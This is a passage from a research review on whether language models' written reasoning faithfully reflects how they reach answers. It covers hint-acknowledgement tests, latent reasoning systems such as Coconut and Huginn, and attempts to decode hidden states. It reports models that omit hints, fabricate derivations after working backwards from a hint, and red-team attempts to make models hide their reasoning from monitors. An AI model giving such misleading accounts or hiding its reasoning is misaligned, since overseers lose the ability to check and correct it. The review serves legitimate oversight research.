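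A model may also have used the reasoning text when it was present but reached its answer another way without it. Researchers have seen networks compensate like this when one internal component is disabled. Nedergaard and Lupyan suggest that people with little inner speech may compensate similarly on some tasks.

A changed answer can also mislead. Barez and colleagues point out that edited reasoning may be unlike anything the model would write, so the answer may change because the text is strange. Amii's *Unreliable narrators* (2026), an article from a Canadian AI institute, states that a model can't tell edited reasoning from its own once researchers restart it. But Claude Opus 4.1 usually disowned the word "bread" when Lindsey inserted it into an answer, so models can sometimes treat an edit as foreign.

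### The hint test

Reasoning text can affect an answer and still leave out other influences on it. Barez and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment by Miles Turpin and three co-authors, who arranged multiple-choice options so that the right answer was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position even when it was wrong, and they wrote detailed arguments for the wrong answers. Their accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and their reasoning never mentioned the position. *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, a 2024 forum post by Nostalgebraist, explains that this rules out the simple picture that the question produces the text and the text alone produces the answer.

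The result closely resembles the stocking study's, except that the models wrote their arguments before they answered, and those arguments may have partly led them to the answer.

In the hint test, a researcher asks a model a question and then asks it again with a hint added, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the researcher checks whether its chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

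$$\text{acknowledgement rate} = \frac{\text{answers that switched to the hint, with the hint acknowledged}}{\text{all answers that switched to the hint}}$$

For example, if a hint changes the answers to 40 of 100 questions, and the written reasoning mentions the hint in 10 of those 40 cases, the rate is 10/40, or 25%. The rate excludes the 60 questions whose answers didn't change.

Yanda Chen and co-authors ran the test on two reasoning models in 2025. According to Barez and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. A similar share of people credited the swinging cord in Maier's two-string problem, but only after persistent questioning. Nobody had asked the models what influenced them, so leaving out the hint is weaker evidence of a mistaken belief than a shopper's denial.

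Models can also change an answer by chance. METR ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice on 198 science questions with no hints. Of the 52 questions it got wrong the first time, it got 16 right the second time. If a hint had pointed to those answers, the test would have attributed the changes to the hint and penalized the model for not mentioning it. Anthropic later corrected for random guessing, but METR objects that a model may rule out one or two options before it guesses.

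### Why the rates differ so much

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave the test to 12 reasoning models with public parameters, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint, all pointing to a wrong answer. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 of 35,856 runs. In those runs, the models acknowledged the hint 69.7% of the time overall. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and were not strongly related to model size.

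DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, almost double the earlier figure. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, the model may have changed, and the judge accepted more kinds of acknowledgement. A third team, whose work Barez and colleagues cite, got 59% for the same model and only 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model.

The measured rate depended heavily on the counting method. Young's main judge, another language model, decided whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second method searched for phrases such as "the professor said" and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of models. For hints about a professor's opinion, the main judge found a rate of 53.9% and the second method found 97.3%. The second method could count reasoning that mentions the professor but argues for the answer on other grounds, while the main judge could reject it.

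It is also unclear which hints models tend to leave out. Young found that models acknowledged hints about a stolen answer key or the grading system more often than a professor's opinion. METR reports that Anthropic found the reverse with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which acknowledged the professor's opinion 60% of the time and never acknowledged the grading code. METR changed how it presented some of the hints and found that small details affected the acknowledgment rate. The hint test is good evidence that models often fail to acknowledge an influence, but one percentage can't describe how faithful a model is in general.

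The calculation excludes most hinted questions. According to *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity*, models kept their correct answer despite a misleading cue in 67–76% of cases, and many of them also didn't mention the cue when they did. Some of those omissions may be harmless, since a cue that had no effect doesn't need to appear in an explanation.

Young also compared the reasoning with the final response, using a rough keyword search. Mentions of the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning texts but only about 28.6% of their final responses. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, they appeared in 93% of the reasoning texts and none of the final responses. Someone who sees only the final response could therefore miss an influence recorded in the reasoning.

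### Omission and falsehood

Barez and colleagues call a chain of thought faithful only if it names every important cause of the answer, so reasoning that leaves out a decisive hint fails their standard even if every sentence in it is true.

Wang also cites unfaithful text as a reason to look for a model's reasoning in its hidden states. Wang thinks a researcher would have to do two things to show that the reasoning happens in the text: change the text's meaning while keeping the amount of computation the same, and show that the model hadn't settled on the answer earlier. Lanham and colleagues inserted mistakes into algebra problems, which comes close to meeting the first condition but doesn't address the second. Wang accepts that part of the reasoning can happen in the text on tasks that need explicit steps.

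In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), Zaman and Srivastava respond to the argument Barez and colleagues first published earlier that year. They argue that the hint test confuses unfaithfulness with incompleteness, because a text can't include everything a model computes in parallel. Ericsson and Simon made a similar point about the gaps in think-aloud records.

Some chains of thought contain falsehoods. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) mentions models that used a hint in the question but wrote that they saw none. Barez and colleagues describe another case, from Lindsey and colleagues' study of Claude's hidden states. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. Claude wrote a derivation in which a cosine came to 0.8, which led to 4. Its hidden states showed that it had worked backwards from the hint to get the 0.8.

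Zaman and Srivastava gave the hint test to three small models and found that at least 80% of the chains left out the hint. They then replaced those chains with three dots. This changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, and 60% in one. They concluded that many chains that fail the hint test are faithful by another measure. The two results are compatible, because a chain of thought can help produce an answer without mentioning the hint.

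The researchers also tested whether more attempts would make the models mention the hint. They generated 128 answers to each question and estimated the probability that at least one of 16 chains of reasoning would mention it. For Google's Gemma 3 4B, the probability was close to 90% when the hint was a professor's opinion. The other two models stayed below 50%, and extra attempts hardly raised the probability when the hint was metadata or black squares beside an option.

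This is weak evidence about a single chain, which is what a user normally gets. If each chain had a 15% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 would mention it is 1 − 0.85<sup>16</sup>, or about 93%. Zaman and Srivastava acknowledge the worry about cherry-picking but argue that, if mentions were random, the probability should have risen for every kind of hint. They also suggest that tight length limits explain many omissions. But Chen and colleagues had found that chains that left out the hint tended to be longer, and Young found no consistent relation between length and acknowledgement across models.

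A third experiment measured how much of the hint's effect passed through the text. Let $x$ be the question and $c$ the model's reasoning about it. Let $x_h$ be the question with the hint and $c_h$ the reasoning the model wrote after seeing it. If $p$ is the probability of the hinted answer, averaged over many questions, then

$$\text{direct effect} = p(x_h, c) - p(x, c)$$

$$\text{indirect effect} = p(x, c_h) - p(x, c)$$

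Suppose the model normally gives the hinted answer a probability of 0.1. Adding the hint but keeping the reasoning written without it raises the probability to 0.4. Leaving the hint out but using the reasoning written with it raises the probability to 0.3. The direct effect of the hint is then 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3, and the indirect effect, through the reasoning, is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2.

With the professor hint, the indirect effect was reliably above zero in all three small models, although the chains didn't mention the professor. This is good evidence that the text influenced the answers. With the metadata hint, which states the answer, most of the effect was usually direct. In the larger reasoning model Qwen 3 32B, the reasoning written after that hint made the hinted answer less likely.

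Omitting the hint is arguably more serious if the hint affects the answer through the written reasoning. A reader might be persuaded by the argument for C without knowing that the model wrote it only after seeing that a professor favoured C. The students who analysed their reasons for liking a jam may have been misled by their own arguments in a similar way.

Zaman and Srivastava checked their automatic judge by hand and found that it had caught only 31% of the chains that mentioned the hint, so some chains counted as omitting the hint had mentioned it. Their conclusions held when they repeated two of their tests on chains containing none of the hint's words. They don't claim that all chains of thought are faithful. Barez and colleagues accept that the hint test can overstate unfaithfulness, but argue that any notable degree of it is still dangerous.

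### When the hint itself takes work

The hints in the original tests give the answer directly. METR found that Anthropic's hints about a professor, the metadata and the grading code were trivial for every model it tested, so the models had no need to write about them. METR therefore made hints that required some reasoning. In one, two colleagues email about a riddle in which a donkey eats 3 inches of a piece of pasta and leaves 8, and one of them adds that the target answer is 4 more than the solution. The solution is 11, so the hint points to 15.

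METR gave Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B such hints for maths problems that the model had failed in all ten attempts. The answers were whole numbers rather than multiple-choice letters, so a model that got one right had almost certainly used the hint. Among 21,272 runs in which the model needed written reasoning to understand the hint, METR found only three that plausibly left out both the steps and any mention of the hint. METR says it may have misclassified even those three.

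Under METR's relaxed definition, reasoning is faithful if it shows the steps of the calculation. In an example METR invented, the hint reads "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". The model writes that it saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, then wonders what 16 plus 7 is, and answers 23. METR counts this as faithful in the relaxed sense, although the model lies about the dream. Under METR's strict definition, which requires the model to acknowledge the hint, the models were unreliable even on complex hints.

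Maier's professor was accurate in the same limited way. He reported picturing monkeys, but not what had made him think of them. METR's results are good evidence that a model's text contains the steps the model needs, but the hint test is still good evidence that the text can misrepresent where those steps came from.

An overseer may be able to tell from a model's reasoning steps alone whether it used a hint. METR had OpenAI's o3 model make this judgment by reading the reasoning without seeing the hint. It correctly identified 99.3% of the runs that used a hint and 96.2% of the runs that didn't. It did almost as well on trivial hints, even though the models often failed to acknowledge them.

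These figures are probably higher than an overseer could expect in practice. By default, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ignored many of the hints more than 85% of the time, so METR wrote an unusual prompt that pushed models to use them. The runs with and without hints also came from different kinds of prompt, which may have made them easier to tell apart. Specialists spent 119 hours trying to get the models to hide what they were doing, and made the text less faithful on easy hints but not on hard ones. METR says this doesn't show that the models can't hide their reasoning, and training might teach them to.

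METR also expects the text to reveal much less about simple influences, such as a model marking down a job applicant because of her race or sex. A model can do that without writing out any steps. Nisbett and Bellows's participants were similarly unreliable at identifying which details had made them like an applicant. An overseer worried about discrimination would do better to change the applicant's details and check whether the model's decision changes.

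Amii concludes from the hint and editing experiments that people who think aloud can usually be trusted to say what they are thinking, but models can't. The comparison is uneven because it judges people by whether they report their steps and models by whether they report an influence. People are also poor at naming influences, and models usually write down the steps they need. A fairer comparison would give people and models the same hard problems with the same hints, and ask neither to explain.

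## Reasoning in hidden states and attempts to read it

METR could follow a model's steps on a hard problem by reading its text, because a transformer has to write down intermediate results when it can't solve a problem in one forward pass. In latent reasoning, the model carries these results in hidden states instead, so a person trying to follow the reasoning sees only long lists of numbers.

### Feeding a hidden state back in

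Normally each forward pass starts from the embedding of the token the model has just written, which is the vector that represents that token as input. Hao and colleagues built a system called Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", which skips the word and feeds the last hidden state straight back in:

$$\text{Written reasoning: } \text{input}_{t+1} = e(x_{t+1}) \qquad\qquad \text{Coconut: } \text{input}_{t+1} = h_t$$

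Here $e(x_{t+1})$ is the embedding of the token the model has just written, and $h_t$ is the hidden state from which it would have picked that token. A hidden state used this way is called a thought vector. One marker starts the silent stretch and another ends it, after which the model resumes writing.

Models need training before they can use their own hidden states as input, and Hao and colleagues introduce these thought vectors gradually. Suppose the written solution to the triangle problem has three steps: the third side is the square root of 169, the square root of 169 is 13, and the three sides add up to 30. The model first practises on full written solutions. The researchers then replace the first step with one or more thought vectors and train the model to predict the remaining steps and the answer. Next they replace the second step, and so on until only vectors remain between the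 question and the answer. They score only the text that follows the vectors. Hao and colleagues point out that this encourages the vectors to help the model predict later text, not to compress the deleted steps.

Without the gradual schedule, a model trained to use thought vectors with only questions and answers as data did no better than a model trained to answer without reasoning.

In Vygotsky's account of inner speech, children similarly talk aloud before they talk silently, and the silent form is still a kind of speech, though abbreviated. Fernyhough thinks people can expand it again when a task gets hard. Coconut's vectors, by contrast, don't have to correspond to the deleted sentences. They may be more like the steps that an expert once had to spell out and no longer notices.

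### Running the same layers again

Geiping and colleagues also added hidden computation with Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model that runs the same block of layers repeatedly before it writes a token. According to *LoopCoder-v2* (2026), a later paper on looped models, Huginn can run the block up to 50 times. The extra computation needs no extra text, but it takes time, and standard software stores separate data for each pass.

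Coconut does its hidden computation at separate positions between the question and the answer, so a researcher can, for example, remove only the third thought vector. A recurrent-depth model like Huginn does its hidden computation before producing each token, including the tokens of any reasoning it writes. An overseer could therefore read its chain of thought and still miss a great deal of computation done between one word and the next.

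### The argument from brain scans

Hao and colleagues use brain-imaging studies to argue that a model should be free to reason without words. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) go further in *Latent Chain-of-Thought as Planning*. They want a reasoning system to mirror the human distinction between thought and language, and describe language as merely a "low-dimensional projection" of thought.

The scans support part of this. Kean's study, for example, is good evidence that adults can find rules and solve pattern puzzles with little help from their language areas. But other brain areas did that reasoning, and Coconut has no counterpart to them, because the same layers produce its thought vectors and its sentences. PLaT, a system from Wang and colleagues, is closer to the human arrangement because it has one network for planning and another for putting the plan into words. But the planner is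 an adapted language model, and it learns from written solutions.

Brain scans can't show how well latent reasoning works. Wang and colleagues compared several methods on GSM8K, a standard set of school maths problems. The table shows how often each method gave the right answer in a single attempt.

| Model | Written reasoning | Coconut |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 35.3% | 32.9% |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 50.0% | 27.5% |
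| Llama, 3 billion parameters | 58.9% | 28.4% |

Coconut was more than three times as fast on GPT-2, but it fell far behind on the two larger models. A competing team ran these tests and had to change one of Coconut's training settings for the middle-sized model. Hao and colleagues, who developed Coconut, found that it beat written reasoning on a logic puzzle called ProsQA.

### Projecting the vectors onto words

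A thought vector would resemble the wordless thoughts that Hurlburt's participants reported if it held definite content about the problem and the model then used that content. Researchers can look for this content by multiplying the vector by the matrix that the model normally uses to score possible next words.

Hao and colleagues decoded a model's hidden reasoning vectors into tokens for a word problem whose answer is 3 × 3 × 60 = 540. The most likely tokens for the first vector included "180" and "9". These are the results of the two possible first steps, 3 × 60 and 3 × 3, so the vector seemed to hold both.

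In ProsQA, the model gets facts about how made-up categories, such as "lempus" and "bompus", are related, and must use them to find a path from a character to a category. Hao and colleagues made the model go back to writing after a single vector and measured how likely it was to name each category next. Three of the four possible first steps had probabilities of 0.33, 0.32 and 0.16, and the fourth, a dead end, had 0.01. After a second vector, the model had mostly settled on one path. The researchers conclude that the model explores several paths at once, whereas a written step has to name one of them.

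Some of these thinking-like patterns also appear where latent reasoning can't be the cause. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) tested CODI, a method that trains thought vectors to imitate the hidden states of a model that reasons in text. An earlier team had reported that CODI's vectors alternate between storing a result and computing the next one, but the 2026 tests found the same pattern in comparison models that lacked the feedback loop or the special training. A number decoded from a vector may therefore have nothing to do with the method that was supposed to put it there.

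*Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) describes two ways of turning Huginn's intermediate states into words while it did arithmetic without writing its working. Neither showed much sign of a step-by-step calculation, though this doesn't rule one out. Huginn also did significantly better on GSM8K when it could write its reasoning.

*Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) reports the most encouraging results, from a study of two leading latent-reasoning models. When the models needed their vectors and answered correctly, the researchers could decode the known correct steps up to 65–93% of the time. They also developed a method that searches for a valid sequence of steps without knowing the solution, and it found one for most of the correct answers but only a minority of the wrong ones.

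An overseer could treat a failed search as a warning that the answer may be wrong. But a solution is easier to find in a vector when one knows what a solution looks like. Overseers worry most about reasoning that nobody expected, and neither method tests whether such reasoning would show up.

### Swapping and removing the vectors

Content that researchers can decode from a model's hidden states may play no part in its answer. To test whether it does, researchers change the hidden-state vectors, much as Lanham and colleagues changed the sentences in a chain of thought.

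Hao and colleagues ran an early version of this test. They trained a second model on the same schedule, with a repeated pause token in place of each of Coconut's thought vectors. On ProsQA, the second model scored 96.6% and Coconut 97.0%. On GSM8K, they scored 24.1% and 34.1%. The vectors helped with arithmetic but made almost no difference on ProsQA, the puzzle that had provided the evidence for searching several paths at once. The model with pause tokens may also have been searching, using the hidden states it computed at those positions without feeding those states back in as input.

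In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) replaced models' reasoning with reasoning from a different question. They trained four models on logic problems, some to reason in text and others in five thought vectors, and tested them on multiple-choice exam questions. The table shows the models' accuracy with their own reasoning and with the swapped reasoning.

| Model | Written reasoning | Thought vectors |
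|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 8B | 62.8% → 43.4% | 60.9% → 61.0% |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 75.2% → 25.3% | 39.7% → 40.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.2% → 37.3% | 71.3% → 69.9% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5% → 23.7% | 74.4% → 71.0% |

The wrong text changed more than half of the answers, while the wrong vectors changed between 8% and 23% and hardly affected accuracy. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the vectors are placeholders and that the model reasons elsewhere. That is a reasonable interpretation of this experiment, but the models had learned to use their vectors on logic problems, so they may never have learned to put anything useful in them for exam questions about history or medicine.

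Two studies from June 2026 found that the vectors do matter. In *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026), removing the earliest vectors changed the answer most often, and transplanting vectors from another problem pushed the model towards that problem's answer. *Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence* (2026) introduces Switch, a model that reasons in text and can switch to a silent mode. The study reports that the silent step does computation specific to the problem, nearly all of it in the first hidden state after the switch.

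Differences between tasks probably explain some of the disagreement. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* reports that on logic problems the models could almost always reach the same answer without any vectors, and *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* also found that the need for them depends on the task. The need for written reasoning varies too, since Lanham's model relied on its text for algebra but hardly at all for easy science.

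### A chess model that ignores what its vectors contain

Kshirsagar (2026), in *The Weight of Silence*, carried out the most detailed set of these tests on a single model. He trained Qwen3-14B on 12,002 chess positions, each with a best move and a written explanation in five sections. He then began replacing the sections with thought vectors, two per section, as in Coconut. With two sections replaced, 48% of the model's moves were legal. Replacing a third lowered this to 19%, so he went back to the version with two sections replaced. Reinforcement learning that rewarded legal and good moves then raised its share of legal moves to 61%.

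Kshirsagar then changed the contents of the four positions, both before and after the reinforcement learning. The table shows the percentage of legal moves, measured on 100 boards before the training and 1,000 boards after it.

| Contents of the four positions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own vectors | 48% | 56.7% |
| One average vector, the same for every board | 48% | 56.5% |
| Random vectors of similar size | 48% | 55.5% |
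| Nothing, with the positions removed | 44% | 54.7% |
| A padding token | 39% | 46.1% |
| Zeros | 1% | 11.3% |

Replacing the vectors with an average or with random numbers made no reliable difference. Removing them lowered the score by two points in the larger test, a small but real loss. Only replacing them with zeros was disastrous, which Kshirsagar attributes to the fact that the model had never received such an input. The vectors were almost identical from one board to the next, much like a player muttering "let me see" before every move. Their average similarity was 0.992, on a scale where 1 means they point the same way.

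Kshirsagar thinks that training with the vectors changed the model's parameters, and that the changed parameters produce the better moves regardless of what fills the silent positions. He also tried letting reinforcement learning adjust the contents of the positions directly. That version reached only 50% legal moves, though he accepts that it may simply have been harder to train.

This result comes from one training run of one model, which played poorly. It matched a strong chess program's choice on about 10% of boards, roughly the same as picking legal moves at random. A model that hardly analyses the board may have nothing useful to store in its vectors, so the result may not carry over to a model that plays well.

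Kshirsagar compares his results with those for Switch. On problems that Switch had solved using its silent mode, substituting a random vector lowered accuracy by 9.5 points, skipping the silent step lowered it by 19 points, and substituting zeros lowered it from 100% to 33.3%. The order of severity is much the same as in his chess results, yet the team that built Switch interprets its results as evidence that the silent step contributes to the model's answers. The loss from random vectors suggests that the content of the silent step matters. But the test included only problems that Switch had got right, so any disturbance could only lower the score, and some of the loss may be chance.

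Kshirsagar uses "confabulation" for a model's false claims about a chessboard, whereas a psychologist would keep the word for a false account of why the model chose its move. Before reinforcement learning, the model declared checkmate on 19 of 100 boards, none of which was checkmate. It justified these claims in nearly the same words each time, changing only the piece and the square.

### Reasoning in invented tokens

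*Thinking Without Words* (Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo, 2026) describes a way of reasoning that falls between text and vectors. The model reasons in a reserved vocabulary of new tokens, with names such as A, BB and AE, which have no meaning when training starts. In one example, a car drives to a town at 60 km/h, rests for half an hour, and returns at 80 km/h, taking four hours in all. A normal model needs eight written steps to find that the town is 120 km away. The new model writes 13 of the reserved tokens and then the answer.

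To make the invented tokens useful, Ramji and colleagues first show the model a question, a written solution, a string of these tokens and the answer. While the model learns to produce the answer, they block it from attending to the written solution, so any help from the solution has to come through the invented tokens. They then remove the solution and train the model to produce the tokens from the question alone. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to favour strings that lead to good answers. They report up to 11.6 times fewer reasoning tokens, with comparable results on mathematics, following instructions and questions that combine several facts.

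These tokens are in one way like the word "interview" in Vygotsky's kind of inner speech, which carries a meaning only the thinker knows. An overseer could record them, count them, swap one for another, or notice that the same token keeps appearing before the model does something wrong. But to read them, she would first have to work out what they mean.

The dictionary might also be incomplete. During training, information from the written solution reaches the answer through the hidden states at the tokens' positions, which hold far more information than the choice of token does. Ramji and colleagues found that the model uses a few of its tokens very often and most of them rarely, as people do with words, and take this as a sign that the tokens stand for meaningful ideas. This is weak evidence, because random processes can produce the same pattern.

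### Translating hidden states into sentences

Another option is to leave the reasoning in vectors and train a second system to put it into words. PLaT does this with a Decoder, which turns each vector from the planning network into up to eight tokens of text. The text never goes back into the planning network, so a mistake in the Decoder's wording can't affect later steps, though a mistake in a vector can, because the network computes each vector from the earlier ones.

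The Decoder is a little like the left hemisphere of Gazzaniga's patient P.S., which could speak but had not seen the snow. It receives only the current vector, without the question or the text it has already written, and still produces a fluent line of working. In one respect it has better access, because the vector is part of the process it describes, while P.S.'s left hemisphere had to explain the choice of the shovel with no information about its cause.

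The Decoder's fluency is a poor guide to its accuracy, because it was trained to reproduce solutions written by GPT-4. The planner was trained alongside it, so the vectors must contain enough information for the Decoder to work out GPT-4's steps. That doesn't show that the planner uses those steps to get its results. Claude's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 had the same weakness, because Claude had learned from people's accounts of carrying the 1.

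The same vectors also produce conflicting accounts. The planner always computes the same vectors for a given question, so any variety comes from the Decoder. With the smaller Llama model, a single readout reached the right answer on 36.2% of GSM8K problems, while at least one of 128 readouts was right on 80.6%. Wang and colleagues present this as an advantage, because another program could pick out the best candidate. But if one readout gives a sound calculation and the next a faulty one, an overseer can't tell from either what the planner did.

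Šekrst and Geld's warning about coherent but mistaken accounts applies here too. The remedy is to test the translator on cases where someone already knows the right answer.

Kshirsagar ran such a test on a simpler readout, the Jacobian lens, which lists the words that a hidden state makes the model more likely to output. He first applied it to ordinary written chess analysis, where he could check its output against the piece the model went on to name. At layer 28, the lens identified the piece about 94% of the time. The older method of projecting the hidden state directly onto the vocabulary identified almost none at that layer. The test left out rooks because the model's vocabulary splits the word into several tokens.

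He then applied the lens to the four thought vectors. It returned mostly incoherent words, which were much the same for every board. Without the first test, it would have been unclear whether the vectors were empty or the lens did not work.

The test doesn't fully settle the matter, since a lens that works on written text may still miss something in vectors that the model never turns into text. Vectors that are 99% alike could also differ in some small way that carries information about the board. But the model did almost as well with random vectors, so it was making little use of any such information. Switch's silent step hasn't been checked as carefully. By Kshirsagar's account, the evidence for its content is a single projection onto the vocabulary, and Switch's designers warn against taking this as a faithful record of the reasoning.

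### What readers would lose

If a chain of thought is like the muttering of the woman doing 47 × 6, moving it into hidden states removes from the text steps that the answer depends on. METR found those steps in nearly every run in which a model needed written reasoning to understand a hint. A latent-reasoning model can do the same work without words. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) are enthusiastic about this approach in their survey, *The Latent Space*, but acknowledge that latent vectors lack "direct human legibility". In the best decoding results so far, researchers have recovered solutions that they already knew or could verify.

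Readers would also lose a simple way to test the reasoning. Anyone can change "13" to "14" in the triangle problem and predict that the answer should become 31. Researchers can alter a thought vector just as easily, but they don't know which alteration would mean 14, so they can't tell whether the answer changed in the right way.

If the chain of thought is more like the woman's explanation of why she liked a stranger, the loss is smaller, because a careful reader would already have wanted other evidence. Overseers would still lose admissions like "Let's hack" and the mentions of hints that Young found far more often in the reasoning than in the final response. A developer could ask a latent-reasoning model to explain its reasoning afterwards, but its answer could be as wrong as Claude's account of how it did addition. A translator might do better because it reads the hidden states directly,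 but it would be interpreting them from outside the model, and developers would have to check its account against cases where they already knew what the model had computed.

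## Where the comparison with people breaks down

Claude said it had added the numbers by the textbook method, and the shoppers gave sensible reasons for choosing a pair of stockings. Both explanations were wrong, but similar mistakes can have different causes. People differ from language models in ways that make several inferences from one to the other unsafe.

### One network for language and reasoning

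Kean's two patients could still find rules after brain damage had destroyed much of their grammar, because other brain areas did the reasoning. Ordinary language models are not built with this division, and learn grammar, arithmetic and everything else in a single network. A scan showing little activity in an adult's language areas is therefore no evidence that a model can reason without words.

A division may still develop during training. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) looked for one in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They used 46 tasks covering language, formal reasoning, reasoning about people and reasoning about physical objects. For each task, they wrote pairs of nearly identical prompts with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, and estimated how much each neuron contributed to the change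 in the answer. They then compared the most important 0.1% of neurons for each task. The overlap averaged 12.9% between tasks of the same kind and 3.0% between tasks of different kinds.

The researchers also disrupted these neurons by giving them the values they would have had on the other prompt of the pair. Disrupting the neurons for one language task lowered accuracy on other language tasks by 20.4 points, but on other kinds of task by less than half a point. The models then made grammatical mistakes but could still mostly reason. GPT-2, an old model that can't do the reasoning tasks, showed only a broad split between language and everything else.

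Evelina Fedorenko, who worked on Kean's study, also worked on this one, and the team suggests that this kind of specialisation may be a general property of intelligent systems. Other teams' results fit that idea less well. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, compared circuits, the small parts of a network that are enough to do a task, in five models. The circuit for solving 2 × 1 + 3 was similar whether the sum was given in digits or words, but different from the circuit for writing the same sum out in words. Arithmetic and grammar circuits were largely separate. But Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, found that the circuits for different language tasks also overlapped little, so they could not identify a single language network. Still,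 a circuit for one language task did other language tasks better than reasoning tasks.

Even if Han and colleagues are right, the argument from brain scans doesn't carry over to language models. The brain's reasoning areas can keep exchanging signals for as long as a problem takes, while an ordinary transformer has to write down intermediate results when a problem takes more than one forward pass. A model could have reasoning neurons separate from its grammar neurons and still need words to finish a long calculation.

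Some researchers also dispute the human evidence. Hanna and colleagues mention critics who think the case for a separate language network relies too heavily on fMRI. *Neural basis of linguistic factors involved in thought*, a brain-imaging study of native signers, starts from the view that language supports logical reasoning. It criticizes psychologists for calling tests non-verbal because they use pictures, since people may use language internally to do them. One of its examples is arranging pictures into a story, a task that Baldo's patients with aphasia did badly on.

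### Explanations learned from people

Reasoning models often write "wait a minute" or "aha" while solving a problem. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, suggest that the models may be imitating "cultural routines" in their training text. People write "aha" when they have just realized something, and a model trained on many worked solutions will have learned where the word tends to appear.

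Language models may also learn to give false explanations by copying human writing. That writing is full of rationalisations, such as the reasons customers give for buying things and managers give for hiring people. A model trained on it could explain its choice of stockings by praising the weave, whatever had caused the choice. It could do this without working the way the shoppers' minds did. Because the model would probably give this answer whether or not it shared a mechanism with people, the answer can't show that it does.

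A researcher could separate the two possibilities by training a capable model on text in which nobody explains their own behaviour, but it would be hard to collect enough such text. Errors that a model is unlikely to have copied are more informative. GPT-4o may have made one in Liu and colleagues' vehicle task, where it got stuck on a simple rule, although that habit may come from human text too.

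*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) describes what can happen when a model relies on what it already knows. In one task, models tried to make compiled programs run better, and the real causes were hard to observe. They often chose changes that worked but gave the wrong reason. In a second task, adjusting the settings of a training run, the causes were easier to see, and the models often diagnosed the problem correctly but failed to fix it. The explanations were coherent in both tasks, but the rate of successful actions was 31 percentage points higher than the rate of correct explanations in the first task and 30 points lower in the second.

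These explanations show that a model can give a coherent account of why something worked without knowing the reason. They were about compilers and training runs, so they aren't evidence of whether a model can explain its own behavior.

People also get many of their explanations from others, as Nisbett and Wilson argued, so people and models may well draw on the same stock of explanations. This is a real similarity, but it doesn't show what made the shopper or the model choose, or whether either could have reported it.

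### Reasons for an audience

In 2011, the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber proposed the *argumentative theory of reasoning*, arguing that people evolved the ability to produce and judge reasons mainly to persuade others and decide whom to believe. This would explain why people look much harder for reasons that support their opinion than for reasons against it, since this habit helps an advocate even though it hinders someone trying to find the truth alone. The theory would also explain why groups often solve logic puzzles that most of their members fail alone, since people are better at finding the weak point in someone else's argument than in their own.

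The theory's claim about evolution is hard to test directly, and people clearly also use reasons in private, for example when planning a journey. If the theory is broadly right, though, the shopper's answer about the weave makes more sense. She gave the interviewer a reason he would accept, and that reason didn't have to be the cause of her choice.

A chain of thought need not have an audience. If developers reward only correct final answers, as DeepSeek did in training its R1 model, the training doesn't reward persuasive arguments, and it may not reward accurate ones either. Pavel Izmailov, who works at New York University and Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine that he doubts this kind of training encourages faithful text.

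Developers can also train the reasoning text directly. An earlier version of R1, trained only with rewards, mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. DeepSeek then retrained it on curated English examples, and its accuracy fell, according to Kambhampati and colleagues. DeepSeek was shaping the text for human readers, but to make it legible, not necessarily convincing. We can't apply the argumentative theory to a model without knowing which parts of its output the training rewarded, and companies keep many of these details secret.

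Kambhampati's group has also tested how much the content of the reasoning text matters. They trained transformers to solve mazes, using examples that included the steps a standard search program had taken. They then paired each maze with the steps from a different maze. The models solved about as many mazes when all the examples had the wrong steps as when all had the right ones, and did worse only when right and wrong examples were mixed. The group concludes that a model may benefit from any consistent pattern, whatever it means.

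Those models only solved mazes, and they learned from records in a fixed format. METR tested large general models and found that their written reasoning nearly always contained the steps they needed. Both results can be right, because training on mismatched records seems to produce text that helps the model without meaning anything, while a model that has to store the result of a long calculation benefits from writing down the right number.

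The reasoning text can persuade people even if nobody trained the model to be persuasive. In another of the group's experiments, people who couldn't check a model's answers saw them alone, with the reasoning text, or with a summary of it. Both the text and the summaries made people trust the answers more, including the wrong ones. If a developer rewarded a model for reasoning that readers found convincing, the pressure on the text would be much closer to what Mercier and Sperber describe.

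### Sincere mistakes and concealment

A person who confabulates isn't hiding anything. The half of P.S.'s brain that spoke had no information about the snow, and the shoppers seem to have honestly believed that position had no effect on their choices.

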